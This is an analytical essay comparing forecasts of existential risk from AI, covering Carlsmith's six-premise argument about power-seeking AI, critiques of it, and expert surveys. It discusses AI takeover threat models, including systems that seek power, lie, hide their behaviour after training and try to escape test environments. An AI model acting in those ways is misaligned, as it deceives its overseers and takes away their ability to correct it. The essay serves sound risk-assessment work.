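Over the whole thousand years, the concerned put the risk of severe harm at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.) Rosenberg and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups saw a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

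Speed matters for the sceptics' optimism because most of their reasons for expecting society to cope assume that it will have time to do so. Consistent with this, the event that lowered their median forecast most was a collapse in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level, which would halve the forecast to 0.05%.

However, the thousand-year comparison changes the outcome as well as the period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final forecast was about 170 times the sceptics'. Adding the less extreme harms, still by 2100, reduces the ratio to about 4.6, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. By this measure, the choice of outcome explains more of the convergence than timing does. In percentage points, adding those harms widens the gap from 20 to 27 and extending the period narrows it to 10, which makes timing look more important.

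The groups may also have had different harms in mind. The concerned group put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction before 2100 at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%. Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% must therefore have come from people dying in huge numbers or living miserably, and much of their 30% over a thousand years could come from futures in which humanity survives.

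## Forecasts of Carlsmith's six premises

The adversarial collaboration asked about one event at a time. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) instead gave a probability to each of six steps leading to a catastrophe in which AI systems take power away from humanity by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which later funded the collaboration. Twelve reviewers and a group of superforecasters then gave their own probabilities, mostly for the same six steps, which shows where they disagree with him.

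### The chain

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people.

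Carlsmith worries that such a system would seek power nobody meant it to have, because power is useful for almost any objective. In his premises, a system counts as aligned if it would not seek such power in any situation it actually encounters after deployment.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Technical progress |
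| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Demand, and whether useful work requires planning |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Technical difficulty and incentives to deploy |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Decisions to deploy, and responses to early warnings |
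| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Society's ability to correct failures, and how capable the systems are |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

Multiplying the six gives his overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on these numbers. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his central estimate to more than 10%.

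A chain like this contains less information than a conditional tree because it gives the risk if a premise holds but not if it fails. If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith's risk is about 25% (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). If the third fails, the chain includes no risk, although he accepts that a catastrophe could still happen, for instance if a misaligned system that nobody wanted to deploy escaped during testing. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The chain also cannot show which premise matters most, because halving the probability of any one premise halves the total.

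### Two costs in one premise

Premise 3, often loosely called "alignment difficulty", compares how hard it is to build a system that is safe in use with how hard it is to build an unsafe one that looks good enough for somebody to want to use. The premise can be false because safe systems turn out to be easy to build, which is a technical matter, or because unsafe systems are hard to make attractive, which depends partly on laws, liability and how carefully buyers test what they buy.

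Suppose a safe system takes ten years of work and an unsafe one that passes the usual tests takes two. If regulators introduced tests that took at least nine years of work to pass, premise 3 would become false, even though nobody had learned anything new about alignment. Fierce competition could have the opposite effect by making people willing to deploy systems they would otherwise have rejected.

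Carlsmith's own numbers show this dependence. In an appendix he shortens the argument to three premises and drops the one about strong incentives. His figure for alignment difficulty then falls from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives fewer unsafe systems would look worth deploying. If the premise is 40% likely with strong incentives and 35% likely overall, it must be about 15% likely without them:

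0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 15% = 35%

He was rounding, so the 15% is very approximate. His 40% is not the probability that alignment is technically hard. He separately says he expects it to be very difficult to achieve full alignment, which would hold in every possible situation and not just the ones a system meets.

### Why failures might go uncorrected

Premises 4 and 5 are mostly about how people respond. Carlsmith expects weaker AI systems to misbehave first, for example by lying or trying to break out of a test environment, and expects this to cause alarm. He gives several reasons why the alarm may not be enough. Developers may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will catch. More capable systems will be better at hiding their behaviour, so the warnings may become rarer while the danger grows. Some companies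 or governments may go ahead anyway because they think the risk is small or the prize is large.

He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions continued. An anonymous reviewer thought the comparison misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. That seems right at first, though Carlsmith expects the number of capable developers to grow unless someone prevents it.

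Even so, he gave premise 5 a probability of only 40%. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of ending human control. An AI system trying to take over would need computing power, money and perhaps factories or human helpers, and by then its opponents would have better defences and AI systems of their own.

### What the superforecasters said

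Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for superforecasters at the company Good Judgment to review Carlsmith's work and forecast the same premises. They first worked alone, then on a shared platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters added their judgments. The figures below are medians of everyone's final forecasts as of May 2023. The last two columns show the running product of each set of numbers.

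| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, all so far | Superforecasters, all so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
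| Stated overall | 5% | 1% | | |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. By their medians, there was a 42% chance that the world would have APS systems, strong reasons to build them and a serious alignment problem, which is twice his figure. They put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at about 10%, a little below his 13.5%. They differed much more on whether such a disaster would grow until humanity lost power, which he gave a 40% chance and they gave 5%.

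The last three premises together have a probability of about 25% on Carlsmith's numbers and 0.5% on theirs, a roughly fiftyfold difference. Disempowerment accounts for a factor of 8, high-impact failures for 2.6 and catastrophe for 2.4.

Only premises 4 and 5 are about preventing or correcting failures. Premise 6 is that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith regards this as largely an ethical question. Some reviewers also doubted it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave it 50%, thought the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong and might even be better than ours. Even without premise 6, the gap is large, since the chance of disempowerment is 5.4% on Carlsmith's numbers and 0.5% on the superforecasters'.

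The superforecasters may have put premise 5 at only 5% because they trusted governments more, or because they doubted that any AI system could defeat a world that was fighting back, whoever was in charge. We can't tell which from the estimate, because the premise combines the strength of the AI systems with the competence of the people opposing them.

The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but the group's overall answer was 1%. This can happen even if every forecaster was consistent. Suppose three people give two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. Multiplying each person's two numbers gives 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The columns of running totals are therefore only a rough guide to what any individual believed.

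Carlsmith did not change his estimate much. He said the written arguments hadn't moved him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such long-range questions, and he had already assumed many thoughtful people would give lower numbers. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, though.

### Why the 6% answer is not comparable

The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Almost everything about this question differs from Carlsmith's, so a forecast slightly above his 5% doesn't show that they were more worried than he was.

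The forecast of catastrophe from AGI covers another 130 years. It also assumes that AGI arrives, whereas the 1% and the 5% include the possibility that advanced AI never does. The superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 40% and APS systems by 2070 at 80%, so they apparently considered AGI much harder to achieve. Carlsmith notes that both numbers can be right, though he isn't sure the definitions justify so large a gap. The outcome is also broader, since Open Philanthropy describes it as AGI causing humanity's extinction or permanently curtailing its potential, which could happen without all six premises being true.

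The assumption about AGI is easy to remove:

0.40 × 6% = 2.4%

On the forecasters' numbers, the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe by 2200 is between two and three times the 1% they gave for the chain of six premises. The longer period might explain the whole difference. After the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction given AGI tripled when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200. The 6% is therefore weak evidence that going through six premises made people's estimates too low.

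### The reviewers

The 12 people who reviewed the argument for Open Philanthropy included philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest forecast, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows eight of the reviewers.

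| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
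| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |

Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer gave similar overall probabilities but agreed on little else. Wallace's estimate was only 2% because he doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. If they were feasible, his estimate would rise to about 17%. The anonymous reviewer already expected the systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but thought warning shots would lead people to fix the problems before they did a trillion dollars of damage. Assuming feasibility would raise that reviewer's estimate only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

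The reviewers may also have had different outcomes in mind. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities of claims that it acknowledged were imprecise. Garfinkel said he was unsure what would count as disempowerment beyond obvious cases such as humans being killed off or ruled by an AI government. He asked about a world run by computer emulations of human minds, which could have arisen through voluntary trades. Carlsmith called it an edge case. He added that he would also count as disempowerment a future in which AI systems left people alone but deprived them of resources and opportunities. A reviewer who imagined that future might well give premise 5 a higher probability and premise 6 a lower one.

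### Soares on moderate difficulty and poor institutions

Soares thinks that for things to go wrong, alignment only has to take longer than the time between one group building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He expects that time to be short, and thinks lengthening it would require worldwide coordination that our civilisation can't manage. In his view, even moderate technical difficulty is enough when institutions are this weak. Separate estimates for the six premises don't show this interaction between technical difficulty and institutional weakness.

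He expects the final stage to resemble *Catch-22* more than *Saving Private Ryan*. In one example, developers notice that a system is drawing up plans to kill everyone. They retrain it until the plans stop appearing, although colleagues warn that this only hides the problem. In another, a team knows its system is unsafe but deploys it anyway because a foreign state has stolen a copy and is about to do something worse.

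Soares doesn't expect warning shots to help much either. He thinks a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could usually kill everyone, so few disasters would do that much damage without killing everyone. He also notes that governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous even after the coronavirus, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepted some of this and found the example of virus research fairly compelling. But he thought that the head of an AI company who saw a plan to kill everyone would do more than order retraining. He also pointed out that not all incompetence is dangerous. People are often suspicious of new technology, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a strong reaction even though they were far smaller than the disasters under discussion. If an AI system killed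 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change things, but thought it very unlikely that such a disaster would stop at 50 million deaths.

So their disagreement is partly about institutions and partly about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Soares's 95% estimate for disempowerment depends on both. If capabilities grew gradually, several expensive failures could happen before the fatal one, and his pessimism would depend much more on the coronavirus comparison.

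### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares also objected to the method, arguing that people tend to give each premise a probability near 50% because they like to sound reasonably uncertain. Three premises then give an answer of about 12.5%, and six give about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it depended heavily on the number of steps. This problem is known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

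Multiplication itself is correct if every probability really takes the earlier premises into account. The difficulty is in doing that. Suppose there is an even chance that the world's institutions are competent. If they are, premises 4 and 5 are each 10% likely, and if they are not, each is 90% likely. A forecaster starting from scratch should give premise 4 a probability of 50%. But if premise 4 comes true, the institutions are probably incompetent (a 90% chance), so premise 5 should now be 82% likely:

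0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 10% = 82%

If she forgets to update and says 50% again, she gets 25% for the two premises together instead of the correct 41%. Repeating the mistake over several steps would make the error much larger.

It is hard to tell whether this happened to the superforecasters. They gave disempowerment only 5% even after assuming a trillion-dollar failure, which should have affected their view of how well people were coping. But they may have fully accounted for this and still thought that disempowering billions of people was far harder. Kokotajlo, who worried about the fallacy, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but gave an overall estimate of 65%. Soares's six probabilities multiply to 69%, less than the 77% he got from three, and he took this as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy himself.

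Carlsmith had expected the objection. His three-premise version gives

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

which also rounds to 5%. This is not much of a test, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. He also restated the argument in positive terms, as a case for thinking that we will be fine, and got 95%. Soares replied that this version makes survival easy, because it needs only one of the premises to fail. He wanted to see a case in which survival needs several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these were not his real numbers.

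In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three. If it had even a 20% chance in the remaining cases, the probability of survival would rise from 22.5% to 38%. He also argued that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, anyone predicting that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should have to multiply the probabilities. If a hidden factor, such as general incompetence, links several premises, he would make that factor a premise. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires.

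Carlsmith is right that a single direct estimate isn't automatically better. But his solution also counts against his own list of premises, because institutional competence and the speed of AI progress both affect several of the premises, and neither is a separate premise itself. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, suggested separating out warning shots for a similar reason.

### Lifland's objection to the framing

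The forecaster Eli Lifland thought the bias came from asking how a catastrophe might happen. He wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a state in which an AI catastrophe had become extremely unlikely, and how likely we were to get there. Board-game players often think in a similar way about which positions would put them on course to win.

Asking whether AI will disempower humanity should give the same answer as asking whether humanity will reach a safe state, but Lifland expected people to treat the number of developers differently in each case. Someone asked about disempowerment tends to imagine one system or one group of systems. If they think it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, 5% may seem a sensible answer. But if 20 independent developers each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Someone asked about a safe state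 has to explain what prevents all 20, and any later developers, from causing a disaster. Lifland thought this could justify very high probabilities for some premises, which forecasters avoid because they sound overconfident.

The 64% figure is calculated as if the developers' chances were independent. That is too pessimistic if they all use the same reliable alignment method, and too optimistic if one developer's recklessness pushes the others to hurry. Carlsmith discusses both possibilities in explaining his numbers, so he did not overlook the number of developers, though he may have given it too little weight.

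In his reply to Lifland, Carlsmith said that forecasting a good future was too broad, because people might misuse aligned AI, or something unrelated to AI might go wrong. But he agreed that humanity would need to reach a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower it, and that he could have emphasised this more. Lifland answered that forecasters could leave out the other dangers and still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent disempowerment by AI. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

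## Expert surveys that ask about causes and conditions

A dozen people reviewed Carlsmith's argument, and most of them went through all six premises. Surveys can reach thousands of AI researchers, but each respondent usually answers only one or two questions about catastrophe, so the results depend heavily on how those questions are worded.

Many surveys name a cause, such as people losing control of AI systems, which is different from setting a condition. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. She should say 5% if asked how likely it is that loss of control will cause a catastrophe, but 50% if asked how likely a catastrophe is, supposing that people have lost control.

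### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

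The oldest question about catastrophe asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. In the 2016 edition, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the medians from best to worst were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. (They are separate medians, so they add up to only 80%.)

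This forecast is conditional only on the technology arriving. The 5% covers scenarios where alignment is easy or hard and governments are good or bad.

In 2022 AI Impacts began asking for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and for the probability that the same outcome will result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Neither question assumes HLMI. The table gives the medians for the first three editions. The 2022 figure for HLMI comes from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts), and the 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024).

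| Edition | Respondents | Response rate | Extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | The same, through inability to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The last two columns give a higher probability for catastrophe from one particular cause than for the same catastrophe from any cause. One person couldn't consistently hold both estimates, but different people answered the two questions.

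The question about control also doesn't specify why people would lose it. One respondent might imagine engineers who don't know how to make a system obey, and another a company that skips known precautions and a government that finds out too late. Both would count as human inability to control AI, so the 10% figure combines technical and institutional failure.

In the 2024 edition, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment from AI doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People often answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% when AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, so the median only just reached 10%.

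The pooled mean across versions was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone. Naming a cause may still have affected the answers, because some of the other versions may have raised the pooled mean while others lowered it. In 2023 the mean was 19.4% for the version about control and 14.4% for one that asked only about the next 100 years.

Nine in ten people didn't reply, so the results also depend on who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one researcher who ignored her invitation and guessed that junior people, and those keen to have their voices heard, were more likely to take part. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 edition for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody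 can check the opinions of people who didn't reply. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

AI Impacts also asked how worrying various scenarios were over the next 30 years. In 2024, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers don't rank the causes of existential catastrophe, because someone who thinks deepfakes are certain to do harm may be very worried about them without thinking they could end civilisation.

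### What the answers on difficulty can show

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked some respondents about alignment. Respondents read an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a very capable system with slightly wrong objectives may do things nobody wants. They then rate how important this problem is and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, 57% rated it harder or much harder, according to Grace and colleagues.

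This comparison is a poor substitute for a technical condition, because a researcher can think that alignment is the hardest problem in the field and still expect people to solve it before it matters. Researchers who think it is no harder than the field's other problems can also expect companies to deploy dangerous systems before anyone solves it.

The papers on the 2016 and 2023 editions don't show whether respondents who think alignment is hard also give higher probabilities of extinction, because each paper reports the two sets of answers separately. AI Impacts has since published a reanalysis of the 2023 edition with open-source code, which should make the comparison easier to run.

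Even a strong correlation wouldn't be a conditional forecast. Suppose that respondents who call alignment hard put extinction at 10% on average, while the others put it at 3%. This gap wouldn't show that researchers think hard alignment roughly triples the risk. A respondent in the first group might say 10% whether or not alignment is hard, because she distrusts governments and AI companies. People who worry about AI in general may also be readier to agree that any AI problem is hard. To find out how much difficulty affects respondents' estimates, a survey has to ask each of them for both the risk if alignment is hard and the risk if it is easy.

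There is some evidence that opinions about AI cluster in this way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, is central to Carlsmith's argument, but only 21% of the experts had heard of it. Many experts may therefore have an opinion on the risk without having considered one of the main arguments for it.

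AI Impacts comes closest to asking about an institutional condition when it asks what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose something faster than the current speed, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose something slower. Respondents have to compare possible futures, but they don't say how much better their preferred one would be. Someone who thinks a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% gives the same answer as someone who thinks the risk would only fall to 9%. Others may want faster progress because they expect new medicines, whatever the effect on the risk.

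### Two questions about why the future might go badly

In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked a much smaller and more specialised group about causes. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (about 38%) replied.

In both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that a particular cause would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median estimate was 20% for "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and 30% for AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

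The first question covers institutional as well as technical risk, even though it mentions technical research. Whether humanity does enough research depends on how much the problem requires, which is technical, and on how much people do before they deploy the systems, which is largely institutional. Suppose alignment needs 15 years of work and competing companies deploy after eight. Either an easier problem or a rule that made the companies wait another seven years would have prevented the disaster. Respondents should count this case in full under the first question, even if they think institutions were mostly to blame.

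The table shows how the two questions would probably treat some invented cases.

| What happens | Too little technical research | AI not doing what its deployers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs 15 years of research, but companies deploy after eight | Yes | Yes |
| A reliable method exists, but a company skips it to save money | No | Yes |
| No amount of research could have aligned the system | Unclear | Yes |
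| A dictator uses an obedient AI to seize power for good | No | No |

The third case is unclear because more research couldn't have produced an aligned system, but it might have shown that the task was hopeless and persuaded people to stop.

The second question doesn't isolate technical difficulty either. In the company's case, the engineers had already solved the problem, and the catastrophe happened because their employer was careless. We also can't subtract 20% from 30% and call the remaining ten points the risk from misalignment despite adequate research, because the figures are medians and some cases could fall under the first question alone. For instance, an AI might do exactly what its deployers want when more research would have shown them that it was a terrible idea.

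Bensinger urged caution about the results because people's views may have affected whether they replied, and because many respondents added caveats that the totals leave out.

### Reasoning back from a catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. The survey was sent to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 (56%) replied.

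In one scenario, a single superintelligent system takes control. In another, many AI systems gradually gain influence and eventually push people aside. In a third, society increasingly pursues goals that are easy to measure until people can no longer steer it, without any sudden takeover. The other options were war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their answers.

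The scenarios can't be sorted neatly into technical and institutional failures. The takeovers start with misaligned systems, but governments or companies might have prevented them. A war could start because political leaders were reckless or because a military AI behaved in ways its designers hadn't foreseen.

The definition of the catastrophe was also very broad. It included disasters that humanity could have avoided by making different decisions about AI, even if the mistake was to use too little of it. A disaster that humanity could not stop because it had banned AI might therefore count. One reader called this a "really bad conflation". The reply defended combining the two kinds of disaster, since better decisions about AI would prevent both, but conceded that the instructions should have made this clear.

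Turning answers like these into forecasts requires further numbers. Suppose a respondent says that if there is a catastrophe, there is an 80% chance that alignment will have turned out to be hard. Suppose also that her overall probability of catastrophe is 10%, the median that Clarke and colleagues' respondents gave when asked separately. She then sees an 8% chance of a catastrophe in which alignment is hard and a 2% chance of one in which it is not.

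To get from there to a conditional forecast, we also need to know how likely she thinks it is that alignment is hard.

| Chance that alignment is hard | Risk if it is hard | Risk if it is not | Relative risk of hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08 / 0.80 = 10% | 0.02 / 0.20 = 10% | 1 |
| 40% | 0.08 / 0.40 = 20% | 0.02 / 0.60 ≈ 3% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.08 / 0.10 = 80% | 0.02 / 0.90 ≈ 2% | 8 |

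The respondent would have given the same 80% and the same 10% in every row, even though the rows differ in how much the difficulty of alignment affects the risk. In the first row it has no effect, because alignment turns out to be hard in 80% of catastrophes and in 80% of all the futures she considers possible. In the last row it has a very large effect.

Bayes' theorem shows which numbers are needed:

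P(U|c) / P(U) = P(c|U) / P(c)

The left side is the relative risk, so we can get it by dividing the answer to a backward question by the probability of the condition. To get the actual risk, we also have to multiply by P(U).

The scenarios in Clarke and colleagues' survey need even more care. War made worse by AI appeared there as an explanation of a catastrophe, so the catastrophe is already part of it. If a respondent puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that such a war would be the cause, then she sees a 2% chance of a catastrophic AI war. Somebody planning for a war between AI-equipped armies would want to know how likely the war is to become a catastrophe. If she thinks the chance of any such war is 40%, the answer is 5%. If she thinks it is 4%, the answer is 50%. (This counts only catastrophes that the war itself causes.)

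The reverse approach is to suppose that a catastrophe has been avoided. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say how. They talked mostly about technical solutions, a stronger safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI.

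The question is conditional on the community's work having made the difference, so the answers leave out worlds where the danger was never serious or where governments would have acted anyway. The answers also don't show how well any of the measures would work. Regulation might play a part in half of the cases where that work prevents a catastrophe and still fail nine times out of ten, if people try it often enough.

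The interviews give some idea of why technical and institutional explanations are hard to separate. Seven of the 17 interviewees at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two rejected it. Four emphasised recklessness or lack of care by the companies building the systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher, said the fundamental issue was humanity's inability to solve global coordination problems, and thought an out-of-control AI could eventually emerge from it. In a survey, he might reasonably choose a takeover as the scenario even though he thinks its root cause is institutional.

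### Newer surveys that add a condition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 that comes closer to asking how far safeguards would reduce the risk. It included two scenarios, one assuming business as usual and one with pragmatic mitigations. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. Over three rounds, 272 participants rated 24 risks from AI. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030.

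Business as usual is a vague institutional condition, and experts may disagree about whether it includes laws that governments have passed but not yet enforced, or safety work that companies have promised. Comparing the two scenarios shows how much experts expect mitigation to help overall, but not how much of that help would come from better engineering and how much from stricter rules.

The outcome is also much milder than in the other surveys. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a disaster could qualify without threatening humanity.

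The list of risks separates causes that could easily occur together. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives a probability of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from AI acquiring dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for harm from an AI arms race, without specifying the scenario. If an arms race led a company to release a dangerous system too early, the same disaster could count under both headings, and adding the probabilities would count it twice.

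The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that, in a survey of national security professionals, 61% thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This bears more directly on a decision than most survey answers do. But the survey left out the probability itself, so a respondent who would accept a 1% risk and expects 2% counts the same as one who would accept 30% and expects 40%. The result doesn't show how large respondents think the risk is or what would lower it.

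A single word can add a condition to a survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. The survey adapted AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. A respondent could take this to mean that no government or company slows AI development down, which is a pessimistic institutional condition. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, far above the median of 5% and mean of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023.

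The paper lists the added word "unimpeded" as one possible reason for the gap, along with the self-selected audience, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Any of these could account for a large part of the gap. The organisers could have measured how much the added word raised the answers by randomly giving half the audience the original wording and half the new one.

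## A biological-risk study that varied AI capability and safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is about people using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make biological weapons. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They did so first with nothing assumed, then assuming a technical advance, and then assuming both that advance and new safeguards.

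FRI surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only biosecurity and 17% only laboratory biology. Some came from leading molecular biology labs, others from think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, where people presumably already took the danger seriously.

### The conditions and the answers

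Participants considered 13 scenarios of what AI might be able to do by early 2026. In one, AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. In another, AI enables 10% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and in a third, 50%.

For the two influenza scenarios, FRI also asked how two sets of safeguards would change the risk. Under the first, AI developers would have to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove their protections, and guard against jailbreaking, or tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and RNA to check who their customers are and whether their orders look suspicious.

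These are the experts' median forecasts. A dash marks a combination for which FRI's summary gives no forecast.

| Assumed AI capability | No safeguards specified | Both sets of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | – |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza virus with AI's help | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the VCT | 1.5% | – |

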